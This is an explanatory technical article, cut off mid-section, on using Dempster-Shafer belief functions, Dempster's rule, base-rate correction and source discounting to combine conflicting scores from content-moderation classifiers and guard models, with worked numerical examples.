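# Combining harmful-content classifiers with Dempster-Shafer theory and source discounting

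## Belief functions and the task of combining moderation classifiers

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for representing incomplete evidence and combining evidence from several sources. Unlike ordinary probability, which divides all belief among the possible answers to a question, it allows some belief to stay uncommitted. Engineers often use the theory to merge readings from several sensors. It also fits a problem in online content moderation, where several automatic classifiers score the same post and their scores conflict.

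A platform might run three classifiers on a post that a user has reported and get two high scores for harm, which here means a breach of the platform's rules, and one very low score. The platform can remove the post, allow it, or send it to a human reviewer, but it has far too many posts to send every difficult one to a reviewer. According to *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, Meta reports that AI tools, rather than user reports, already detect about 95% of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram.

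Platforms can choose from several kinds of classifier. A toxicity scorer such as Detoxify learns a fixed set of categories in training and returns a score for each. A moderation API does similar work as a remote service. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) describes two, from OpenAI and Mistral, which return a value between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no label for categories such as hate speech and harassment. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether text is safe. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) contrasts toxicity scorers, whose categories are fixed, with Meta's Llama Guard, which takes its list of forbidden content in the prompt, so an operator can change the rules without training a new model. Guard models can also produce scores. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, derives one from the probability it assigns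 to the word "Yes", according to *FanarGuard* (2025).

Speed and cost are one reason to run several classifiers at once. Kath, Badhe and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) that checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so operators tend to screen everything with small, fast models and save the large ones for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complex harassment. Language coverage is another reason, since Llama Guard 3 works in 8 languages and PolyGuard, another guard model, works in 17.

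Classifiers can also follow different policies by design. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two variants of the guard model Aegis-Guard that share a training dataset. The Defensive variant treats content with the borderline label "needs caution" as unsafe, while the Permissive variant treats it as safe. A platform that ran both would get contradictory answers on the borderline posts even if both models worked as intended.

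Moderation classifiers can give the same sentences very different scores. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems, in versions available by early 2025, on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups of people. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation endpoint) to 0.943 (Mistral's). Some of that gap is probably due to the systems scaling their scores differently. Across all the hateful sentences, the middle half of Mistral's scores spanned 0.014, while the middle half of OpenAI's spanned 0.747, so a 0.9 from one system is not necessarily equivalent to a 0.9 from the other.

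Classifiers disagree less in their labels than in their scores. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested newer models on Bluesky's moderation policy and found that they usually assigned the same label. When two models assigned different labels, they also tended to cite different rules. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between their citation patterns fell from 0.87 on posts where they agreed to 0.48 on posts where they disagreed. These disagreements look more like different interpretations of the policy than random noise, so adding more classifiers may not remove them.

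### Belief with room for ignorance

A classifier can give a post a score of 0.5 for two different reasons. The training data may have contained many similar posts, half of them harmful, or the post may be in a dialect missing from the training data, so the model outputs 0.5 for lack of evidence. The probability is the same in both cases, but a platform would want to treat them differently. For example, a reviewer who speaks the dialect might settle the second case in seconds.

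Some classifiers return a separate confidence value. Mazzoni and Failla tested two of them, Jev and Laya, on moderation benchmarks. Jev's confidence helped pick out posts for human review in several settings, although it was not consistently calibrated (a confidence of 0.8 did not reliably mean the model was right 80% of the time). Laya's confidence was less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

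Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a frame, the set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. For moderation, the frame is {harmful, benign}. A mass function, m, assigns a non-negative number to each non-empty subset of the frame, and the numbers sum to one. Mass on a subset supports the claim that the true answer is in it, without favoring any answer within it. A two-answer frame has three non-empty subsets, so a mass function consists of three numbers: the mass on harmful, the mass on benign, and the mass on the whole frame. The mass on the whole frame is called the ignorance mass because it supports neither answer over the other.

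Dempster (2007), in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, writes such numbers as a triple: the probability "for" an assertion, the probability "against" it and the probability of "don't know". Balanced evidence about the post is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), and no evidence at all is (0, 0, 1).

Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in an answer is the total mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the total mass compatible with it. For any set of answers A:

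Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one answer with A

On the two-answer frame, belief in harmful equals the mass on harmful. Plausibility of harmful adds the ignorance mass, so it equals one minus the mass on benign. The gap between belief and plausibility is therefore the ignorance mass. Both are 0.5 when the evidence splits all the mass evenly between harmful and benign, but with no evidence all the mass is ignorance, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

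Larger frames allow more partial answers. If the frame were {hate speech, harassment, benign}, a classifier that detects abuse but can't identify the kind could assign mass to the pair {hate speech, harassment}. That mass would count towards belief in the pair but not in either member alone.

A belief of 0.3 in harm means that the evidence supports harm to that degree, not that at least 30% of such posts are harmful. Both founders of the theory reject reading an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 as bounds on the true probability of harm. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, explains that he chose the name "belief function" to keep the idea separate from bounds on probabilities, and Dempster points out that true probabilities do not appear anywhere in the theory.

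### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines the mass functions of two independent sources. Independence means, roughly, that no piece of evidence gets counted twice, which is a demanding condition for classifiers that share training data. The rule takes each set from the first source with each set from the second, multiplies their masses, and gives the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common. Where they have none, as with harmful and benign, the product is contradictory. The total of these contradictory products is the conflict, κ. The rule drops it and rescales the rest to sum to one:

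m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − κ)

When κ equals 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result. Otherwise, the order of combination does not affect the result, and neither does a source with all its mass on ignorance. Denœux (2007) sets out both properties with the formal definitions in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*.

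Suppose one source puts 0.6 on harmful and leaves 0.4 as ignorance. A second puts 0.2 on harmful, 0.5 on benign and 0.3 on ignorance. The products are:

| | Second: harmful (0.2) | Second: benign (0.5) | Second: ignorance (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: harmful (0.6) | harmful, 0.12 | conflict, 0.30 | harmful, 0.18 |
| First: ignorance (0.4) | harmful, 0.08 | benign, 0.20 | ignorance, 0.12 |

The combined mass is 0.38 on harmful, 0.20 on benign and 0.12 on ignorance, with the remaining 0.30 in conflict. Dividing the first three masses by 0.70 to exclude the conflict gives 0.54 for harmful, 0.29 for benign and 0.17 for ignorance. The belief in harm is therefore 0.54, and its plausibility, which includes the mass on ignorance, is 0.71.

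The rule also shows why the two kinds of 0.5 need different treatment. When the source with no evidence is combined with one that assigns 0.8 to harmful and 0.2 to ignorance, those numbers stay the same. The source with balanced evidence changes them to 0.83 for harmful, 0.17 for benign and 0 for ignorance, so it removes the other source's ignorance even though it favours neither side. In general, ignorance remains after Dempster's rule is applied only if every source has some. A classifier score that the operator reads as a plain probability has none, so a single such score is enough to make the combined result look fully informed.

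### Origins and the partially reliable witness

Dempster-Shafer theory began in statistics with Dempster's (1967) *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. The paper starts from a probability distribution over one set of possibilities and a mapping from each possibility to one or more answers to a second question. Because a single possibility may be compatible with several answers, the distribution gives only lower and upper probabilities for the second question. Dempster presented the rule for combining sources as a distinctive feature of the approach.

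Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971 and began studying Dempster's papers intensively that summer. In his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, he separated the calculus from statistical inference, applied it to evidence of any kind, and replaced lower and upper probability with belief and plausibility. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer attributes the book's success to its introductory chapters, which treat ignorance plainly, give a simple method of discounting a source, and illustrate Dempster's rule with small examples. He also found a much older case of the rule in the work of George Hooper, an English bishop who calculated in 1699 how much two agreeing witnesses should raise one's belief in an event.

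Shafer's standard illustration also uses a witness. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that a friend, Betty, tells him that a limb has fallen on his car, and he gives her a 0.9 probability of being reliable. Her statement is true if she is reliable, but it may be true or false if she is not. Her testimony therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that no limb fell. The remaining 0.1 is ignorance because, in Dempster's terms, "reliable" maps only to the answer that a limb fell, while "unreliable" maps to both answers.

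A second witness, Sally, also reliable with probability 0.9, gives independent testimony. If she agrees with Betty, both statements are worthless only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The belief that a limb fell therefore rises to 0.99.

If Sally contradicts Betty, they can't both be reliable, which rules out a case that had a probability of 0.81. In the remaining cases, only Betty is reliable (0.09), only Sally is reliable (0.09), or neither is (0.01). Rescaling these probabilities to sum to one gives 9/19 that a limb fell, 9/19 that none did, and 1/19 for ignorance.

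Dempster's rule produces the same numbers, and the example gives a rationale for its last step, since dividing by 1 − κ is ordinary conditioning on the discovery that the two witnesses are not both reliable. The outcome is still a little odd, because Betty's testimony alone left 0.1 as ignorance, yet only about 0.05 remains after Sally flatly contradicts her. Results like this are one reason other combination rules exist.

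A detector's flag on a post can be treated like Betty's statement. In this model, an unreliable witness can still be right. A detector that is reliable 80% of the time and no better than a coin toss otherwise will be right about 90% of the time, because half of its guesses will be correct. If an operator used its accuracy of 0.9 as its reliability in the witness model, the detector would get too much weight.

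A detector differs from Betty in two ways that matter in practice. Shafer judges Betty's reliability by recalling similar witnesses, whereas a platform can count a detector's errors on past posts, which is a better basis as long as new posts resemble the old ones. A detector also usually returns a graded score rather than a plain statement like Betty's, so somebody has to convert the score into masses.

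### Three detectors and one post

A queue of user-reported posts, half of them harmful, can illustrate the whole procedure. Three detectors, A, B and C, score one of these posts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for harm. The operator has calibrated each detector to this queue, so 90% of the posts that A scores 0.9 are harmful, as are 80% of those that B scores 0.8 and 10% of those that C scores 0.1.

The most direct way to use Dempster's rule is to feed it the raw scores. Detector A then puts 0.9 on harmful, 0.1 on benign and nothing on ignorance, and B and C follow the same pattern. Only two products escape contradiction:

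- all three on harmful: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072
- all three on benign: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018

The remaining 0.91 is conflict. Rescaling gives 0.072 / 0.090, or 0.8 for harm.

That is exactly B's score, because A favours harm by nine to one, C favours benign by nine to one, and the two cancel. A post on which two good detectors contradict each other is surely a different case from one on which a single detector is fairly confident, but the combined masses do not show the difference. Belief and plausibility are both 0.8, and ignorance is zero. The disagreement appears only in the conflict of 0.91, which the rule removes when it normalises the masses. The calculation also ignores the detectors' records, so C cancels A even if C often misses a new kind of slur.

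The procedure has five steps. The platform first converts each detector's score into a mass function, which may include some ignorance. It then discounts each mass function by moving a share of the mass to ignorance, based on how reliable the detector has been. Next, it combines the results using Dempster's rule or an alternative that treats conflict or shared evidence differently. It then decides whether to remove the post, allow it or send it to a reviewer. Finally, it keeps the discounts up to date, since a detector's error rates drift as content, policy and model versions change. The platform has to discount before combining because, once the rule has multiplied and rescaled the masses, a result of 0.8 doesn't show which detector should have had less weight.

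## Turning classifier scores into evidence

The first step converts each detector's score into masses on harmful, on benign and on the whole frame. A single score, such as 0.9, can't determine all three because it gives the balance between harmful and benign but not the amount of ignorance. The operator therefore needs more information, such as a calibration record, a table of past errors or a count of similar posts.

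### Calibrated probabilities

The most direct conversion treats the score p as the probability of harm, as in the worked example with detectors A, B and C. It assigns mass p to harmful, 1 − p to benign and 0 to ignorance. Any mass on ignorance has to be added later, when the operator discounts each detector for its reliability.

The conversion needs scores that are calibrated on posts like the ones the platform is judging, and guard models are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks of chatbot prompts and responses. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. The models tended to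 be overconfident, and the error depended heavily on the data. For the original Llama Guard, it was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another.

Some newer guards do better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that their LLaDA-Guard has an average error of 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. An operator can correct scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant fitted on labelled posts. For instance, a constant of 2 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this adjustment cut one guard's error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

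Temperature scaling helps little once the scores have collapsed to the extremes. In the same paper, a guard that reasons before it answers gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. Under Dempster's rule, no other detector can lower a mass of 1 on harmful.

Calibration may also fail to carry over from one use to another. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard's confidence was unstable across interfaces, such as moderating an AI agent or applying a policy supplied in the prompt. Liu and colleagues left out commercial APIs because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". An operator can still calibrate an API from outside by labelling a sample of posts and counting how many in each score band are harmful.

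Even a perfectly calibrated probability may have lost information. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) shows that the class probabilities from these models are normalised plausibilities of an underlying mass function. Many mass functions share the same normalised plausibilities, so balanced evidence and no evidence both give 0.5. A customer who receives only the 0.5 can't tell which it represents, though someone with access to the model's internals could.

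### Hard labels weighted by accuracy

Some services, such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return no score (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *POLY-GUARD*). For classifiers that return only a label, Xu, Krzyzak and Suen (1992), in *Methods of combining multiple classifiers and their applications to handwriting recognition*, proposed building the masses from test results. As Al-Ani and Deriche (2011) describe the method in *A New Technique for Combining Multiple Classifiers using The Dempster-Shafer Theory*, the label gets a mass equal to the share of test cases the classifier got right, the alternatives get the share it got wrong, and the rest goes to the whole frame, which represents ignorance. If the classifier returns no label, all the mass goes to the whole frame. For a detector that is right on 85% of test posts, wrong on 10% and gives no label on 5%, a "harmful"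 label would put 0.85 on "harmful", 0.10 on "not harmful" and 0.05 on the whole frame.

The ignorance mass in this scheme is the rate at which the detector abstains. It is the same for every post the detector labels, however unfamiliar, and is zero for a detector that never abstains. Al-Ani and Deriche raise two further objections: the method discards graded scores, and it doesn't account for classifiers usually performing better on some classes than on others.

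*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation APIs, shows how much the second objection matters. It tested the services on four datasets, each half hateful. On ToxiGen, a largely synthetic collection of implicit hate speech, Amazon Comprehend wrongly flagged 7.2% of the acceptable texts and missed 51.9% of the hateful ones. Its accuracy was 70%, so the method would assign about 0.70 to whichever label the service returned. Yet those error rates imply its flags were right 87% of the time and its "benign" labels only 64% of the time.

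Overall accuracy is a misleading basis for assigning mass, especially when harm is rare. If 2% of posts are harmful, a broken detector that labels everything benign is 98% accurate, and its uninformative label would receive a mass of 0.98. Keeping separate error rates for the two labels avoids this problem. *Decision Support with Belief Functions Theory for Seabed Characterization* (2008) describes one such approach, which builds the masses from a confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each label.

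### Evidence counts with an ignorance term

A third conversion starts from amounts of evidence. Let e(harmful) and e(benign) be the evidence for each answer, which in the simplest case is a count of similar past posts. With K possible answers:

S = K + total evidence

mass on an answer = its evidence / S

ignorance mass = K / S

Here K is 2, which gives the following masses:

| Similar posts | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
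|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 harmful, 1 benign | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 90 harmful, 10 benign | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50 harmful, 50 benign | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

This conversion separates the two kinds of 0.5, but the K in the ignorance term is a choice. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as a prior weight. If the operator set that weight to 10 instead of 2, nine harmful posts and one benign post would leave half the mass as ignorance.

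*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) applies these formulas by training a neural network to output the evidence itself, so the evidence is no longer a count of anything. According to *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), the training aims to give low belief to inputs with no evidence. It does not guarantee this. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) adds that the classical version of the method hinders the learning of evidence, especially for ambiguous samples. The method is supposed to distinguish a post that divides well-informed people from one unlike anything the model has seen, but this problem could make the two look alike.

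*A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) describes another way to produce an ignorance mass, using a rule-based classifier that assigns more mass to "I don't know" where training data are sparse. The classifier outperformed voting and single-rule decisions on average across 30 datasets. Like the previous approach, this one requires control over the model. A platform that rents its detectors can instead base the ignorance mass on how many of its own labelled posts have a similar score, language and topic, if it has enough labelled posts and a sensible definition of "similar".

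### Dempster's rule as naive Bayes

When two detectors supply plain probabilities p₁ and p₂, all the mixed products are contradictory and Dempster's rule reduces to a normalised product:

m(harmful) = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

In terms of odds, the rule simply multiplies, which is why A and C cancelled out in the worked example and left B's 0.8.

Naive Bayes, a standard classification method, also combines sources by multiplication, assuming that they are independent given the true label. It multiplies the prior odds of harm, meaning the odds before any detector has scored the post, by a likelihood ratio for each detector. This ratio is the probability of the detector's score on a harmful post divided by the probability of that score on a benign one.

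A calibrated score already includes the prior, because its odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of three scores therefore counts the prior three times. If half the posts are harmful, the prior odds are 1, so the repetition has no effect and Dempster's rule agrees with naive Bayes. The worked example could use the scores directly because its queue was evenly split between harmful and harmless posts.

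*Dempster-Shafer vs. Probabilistic Logic* (Hunter, 2013) proves that Dempster's rule agrees with probability theory for any number of exclusive, equally probable answers, and shows how badly the rule can fail otherwise. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.999, and two independent pieces of evidence each give it a probability of 0.9. Dempster's rule returns about 0.99, but the correct answer is 0.075, because each 0.9 is lower than the prior and is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

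### The base-rate error

Moderation has the opposite problem, because harm is rare. Annotators for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly sampled Bluesky posts unsafe. Suppose that 2% of a platform's posts are harmful, and three independent detectors each give a post a calibrated score of 0.2. The post is ten times as likely to be harmful as an average one, according to every detector. Dempster's rule, applied to the raw scores, takes anything below 0.5 as evidence for benign:

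- harmful: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008
- benign: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Rescaling gives 0.008 / 0.520, or about 1.5% for harm, which is lower than the rate for a post nobody has checked.

The correct calculation removes the prior from each score before combining them, then applies it once. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1/49, and the odds for each score are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. Dividing each score's odds by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of 49/4, or 12.25. The product of the three ratios is about 1,838, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives odds of about 37.5 to 1, or a probability of harm of about 97%.

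On a stream where 2% of posts are harmful, a score of 0.2 is as strong as a flag from a good detector. On Civil Comments, a dataset of longer human-written comments, Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon Comprehend caught 91.9% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 12.25. If those error rates held on this stream, one flag would mean a 20% chance that the post is harmful.

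An ignorance term does not prevent the error. If each 0.2 came from 20 harmful and 80 benign posts, the count-based masses would be about (0.20, 0.78, 0.02), and Dempster's rule would still put only about 2% on harmful. The operator has to deal with the prior explicitly:

1. Find the share of harmful posts in the data used to calibrate each detector. It may differ between detectors.
2. Convert each score to odds and divide by the prior odds of that calibration data, which leaves the likelihood ratio.
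3. Convert each likelihood ratio to masses, then discount and combine them.
4. Combine the result once with the prior for the stream being moderated, entered as a mass function of its own. Here that is (0.02, 0.98, 0).

For the third step, the operator can turn a likelihood ratio L into the probability it would imply under an even prior, L / (1 + L). A ratio of 12.25 gives masses of (0.925, 0.075, 0). An alternative, which goes back to Shafer and appears in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (2020), sets the plausibility of each answer to its likelihood divided by that of the best-supported answer. Harmful then has a plausibility of 1 and benign has one of 1 / 12.25, which gives masses of (0.918, 0, 0.082) and keeps some ignorance. Without discounting, both versions lead to 97% after the fourth step, though their masses differ before it. The paper acknowledges that the second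 version is disputed. Halpern and Fagin argued from a set of plausible requirements that only an ordinary probability can represent statistical evidence.

Restoring the prior removes all remaining ignorance, because the prior has none. An operator who wants to use ignorance to decide what to send to reviewers should therefore record it before the fourth step.

The first step matters because half the examples in many benchmarks are harmful. A score of 0.9 calibrated on such a benchmark corresponds to only about 16% on a stream with 2% harmful posts, assuming that the detector's scores within each class, harmful and benign, are distributed the same way in both. LLaDA-Guard makes the conversion easier because it estimates the likelihood ratio directly, by comparing how well "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. Lek and colleagues turn this ratio into a probability by assuming equal priors, but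 an operator could skip that conversion and use the ratio.

The prior also has to be roughly right. If an operator in the three-detector example assumed a prior of 5% instead of 2%, the combined probability would fall from 97% to 85%, and at 10% it would be 56%. Prevalence varies greatly with how a platform selects posts, so a queue of user reports needs its own estimate. In the Bluesky study, 34.6% of the unmoderated posts that most resembled moderated ones were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of the random sample. The 97% also depends on the detectors being independent. If they were three copies of one model, the correct combined probability would still be 20%.

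### Choosing the frame

So far the frame has been {harmful, benign}, but vendors' categories are narrower, and they overlap. The theory requires exactly one answer in the frame to be true. A post that attacks a named person over their religion may be both hate and harassment, so {hate, harassment, benign} can't be the frame.

Suppose that a hate detector assigns 0.9 to hate and a harassment detector assigns 0.9 to harassment, each with 0.1 as ignorance, and that both are right. On the exclusive frame they still contradict each other, as Betty and Sally did, and Dempster's rule returns 0.47 for hate, 0.47 for harassment and 0.05 for ignorance. Belief that the post breaks some rule is 0.95, but belief in each violation is below one half, so a platform that enforces each rule separately might leave the post up.

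One solution is to use a separate harmful-or-benign frame for each policy, so that whether a post breaks the hate rule and whether it breaks the harassment rule are separate questions. Each detector provides evidence on the questions it covers and assigns all its mass to the whole frame on the rest. In the example, belief is 0.9 on both questions and there is no conflict. However, separate frames cannot represent evidence that a post breaks one rule or the other, such as a general toxicity score. They also don't represent how the violations are correlated. If two rules each have a 60% probability of being broken, the probability that at least one is broken could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

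The other solution is a larger frame that lists every combination: neither rule broken, hate only, harassment only, and both. A hate detector's mass then goes to the set {hate only, both}. *Fusion of evidential CNN classifiers for image classification* (2021) formalizes this step as vacuous extension, which transfers a mass to a more detailed frame without dividing it among the new answers. The two detectors no longer conflict. Combining them puts a mass of 0.81 on "both" and gives a belief of 0.9 in each violation and 0.99 in at least one. A toxicity detector could assign its mass to the set of all three violating answers.

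The larger frame has 2ⁿ answers for n policies, so Bluesky's nine main moderation labels would need 512. It can also lead to a subtle mistake, which Hunter illustrates with a lottery and considers a serious defect in Dempster's rule. An equivalent moderation example uses an exclusive frame with one benign answer and nine kinds of harm. A binary detector puts 0.5 on benign and 0.5 on the set of all nine harms. A second classifier can't distinguish the ten answers and gives each a score of 0.1. Dempster's rule then raises belief in harm from 0.5 to 0.9, because the even scores imply a 90% prior for harm. If the operator had entered them as ignorance, belief would have stayed at 0.5.

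Separate frames are the better default for most platforms because they are easy to calibrate and match the way platforms write and enforce rules. The larger frame is worth using only when important evidence concerns several rules together, or when the penalty depends on the combination of rules broken.

### Disagreement over definitions

Using separate frames does not settle which vendor category is evidence about which rule. Hate speech targets people as members of a group, whereas Hartmann and colleagues quote a definition of toxicity that covers any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. They found that some services do not define their categories clearly. For their audit, they had to choose the categories that best matched each dataset and take the highest score among them.

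Researchers make this choice differently even for the same product. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses the "identity attack" score from Google's Perspective API as the closest match to hate speech, while Fasching and Lelkes use its toxicity score. Some of the disagreement found in such comparisons may therefore come from the mapping.

A test by Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, comes close to isolating the effect of definitions. They ran three systems on HateCheck, a set of template sentences about seven commonly protected groups, counting only each system's hate categories. They then put three new targets into the templates: Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1:

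| System | Original groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective | 0.851 | 0.143 |

The hostile language came from the same templates, so a failure to recognise hostility is unlikely to explain the fall. When Willats and colleagues counted all of Perspective's categories instead of identity attack alone, its score on the new groups rose from 0.143 to 0.771. Perspective detected much of the abuse but did not classify it as an attack on identity. A platform that protects homeless people should therefore treat a low identity-attack score on such a post as ignorance. Treating the score as evidence that the post is benign would create a conflict with OpenAI's system, even though the two systems differ mainly in scope.

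The Bluesky study found similar patterns in newer models. Qwen 3.5 often labelled posts "porn" when Gemma 4 had labelled them "sexual" or "figurative", and often labelled posts safe when Gemma had labelled them "rude". The first kind of disagreement disappears if the platform only needs to decide whether a post is adult content, but the second remains because the models disagree about whether the post breaks any rule.

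Giving a detector the platform's own policy may not make it apply the platform's definitions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14 on random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and supplying the full policy did not eliminate the difference. It is more dependable to label a sample of posts under the platform's rules and calibrate every vendor score against those labels, separately for each rule and, where the data allow, for each targeted group. A vendor category that has little to do with the rule will then have a likelihood ratio near 1, whatever its name.

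Plain errors will remain after that. All five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues missed implicit hate speech and wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). These are mistakes under any reasonable definition, and detectors that make them at different rates will still contradict each other even when they are meant to detect the same thing.

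## Setting discounts for unreliable classifiers

The second step weakens each detector's masses before the platform combines them. A detector with a poor record, such as C if it often misses a new kind of slur, then still contributes to the result but has less influence on it.

### Shafer's discount

Shafer introduced the operation in his 1976 book. It takes a discount rate α between 0 and 1, multiplies every mass by 1 − α, and adds α to the ignorance mass:

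discounted m(A) = (1 − α) × m(A), for every set A smaller than the whole frame

discounted m(frame) = (1 − α) × m(frame) + α

A discount rate of 0 leaves the masses unchanged, while a rate of 1 moves all the mass to ignorance, so the source has no effect under Dempster's rule. In some papers, α is instead the reliability, or one minus the discount rate, so anyone copying a formula has to check which convention it uses.

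Shafer justified the discount intuitively. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory called the transferable belief model, later derived it from a simple model of the source. *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) sets out the derivation. In this model, the source is reliable with probability 1 − α and unreliable with probability α. If it is reliable, the operator accepts its masses as they are. If it is unreliable, the operator learns nothing from its output and assigns a mass of 1 to the whole frame. Averaging these two mass functions, with weights 1 − α and α, gives Shafer's formula.

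Mercier and colleagues point out that the discounting formula stays the same if the operator has a belief of 1 − α that the source is reliable and leaves the other α uncommitted, so the operator doesn't need a probability that the source is unreliable. Betty's testimony about the fallen limb is a special case, with a mass of 1 discounted at a rate of 0.1.

In the three-detector example, suppose the operator has some doubt that each detector's calibration still applies to the post. A's calibration is recent, so its rate is 0.1. B's vendor has released a new version since the last calibration, so B gets 0.3. C's calibration sample contained few posts with the latest slurs, so C gets 0.2. The discounted masses are:

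| Detector | Score | Discount rate | Harmful | Benign | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The belief and plausibility of harm were equal for the raw scores but now differ. They are 0.81 and 0.91 for A, 0.56 and 0.86 for B, and 0.08 and 0.28 for C.

Discounting shrinks a detector's harmful and benign masses by the same factor, so A's harmful mass is still nine times its benign mass. The only effect is that other detectors can outweigh it more easily, and even a tiny discount can matter. Under Dempster's rule, no other detector can outweigh a guard model that returns a score of exactly 1, but a discount rate of 0.01 moves some of that model's mass to ignorance, so enough contrary evidence can overturn it.

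### Reliability that depends on the true answer

A single rate assumes that a detector is as unreliable on harmful posts as on benign ones, which is often false. On ToxiGen, for example, Amazon Comprehend missed hateful texts far more often than it flagged acceptable ones. Contextual discounting, which Mercier, Quost and Denœux developed, uses a separate rate for each true answer. Let α_H be the rate that applies if the post is really harmful and α_B the rate if it is really benign. On two answers:

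discounted m(harmful) = (1 − α_B) × m(harmful)

discounted m(benign) = (1 − α_H) × m(benign)

discounted m(frame) = m(frame) + α_B × m(harmful) + α_H × m(benign)

The rate for benign posts weakens the mass on harmful because a detector that is unreliable on benign posts may flag one by mistake, so its flag is compatible with a benign post. Its low scores keep their weight because it would have flagged a harmful post. When the two rates are equal, the result is the same as Shafer's discount.

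With three or more possible answers, contextual discounting can also preserve partial information. Mercier and colleagues describe a sensor that distinguishes airplanes, helicopters and rockets, and assigns a mass of 0.5 to airplane and 0.5 to rocket. Suppose the sensor is unreliable only when the target is an airplane, with a discount rate of 0.4. Contextual discounting moves 0.2 from rocket to {airplane, rocket} and leaves the mass on airplane unchanged. Shafer's discount at the same rate would move 0.4 to the whole frame, which makes a helicopter more plausible even though the sensor is reliable when the target is a helicopter.

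A source can be reliable on a class and still be wrong when it reports that class. Mercier, Lefèvre and Delmotte (2010), in *Belief Functions Contextual Discounting and Canonical Decompositions*, illustrate this with a sensor that recognised all ten objects of type a but also labelled five of the ten objects of type b as a. They treat it as fully reliable on a and fully unreliable on b. A report of type a then becomes total ignorance, while a report of type b keeps all its mass, because the sensor would have recognised an a. This is harsh, since ten of the fifteen reports of type a were right. A discount rate of 0.5 for type b, equal to the sensor's error rate on that type, would leave half the mass on a.

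Moderation has a similar problem with dialects and less common languages. Suppose detector A recognises abuse in a certain dialect but often mistakes its ordinary expressions for slurs. The operator might set α_B to 0.5 and α_H to 0.1 for posts in that dialect. These numbers are illustrative. The table compares the result with a single rate of 0.3, the average of the two, and lists the masses as harmful, benign, ignorance:

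| Score | Contextual rates | Single rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45, 0.09, 0.46 | 0.63, 0.07, 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.42, 0.28, 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05, 0.81, 0.14 | 0.07, 0.63, 0.30 |

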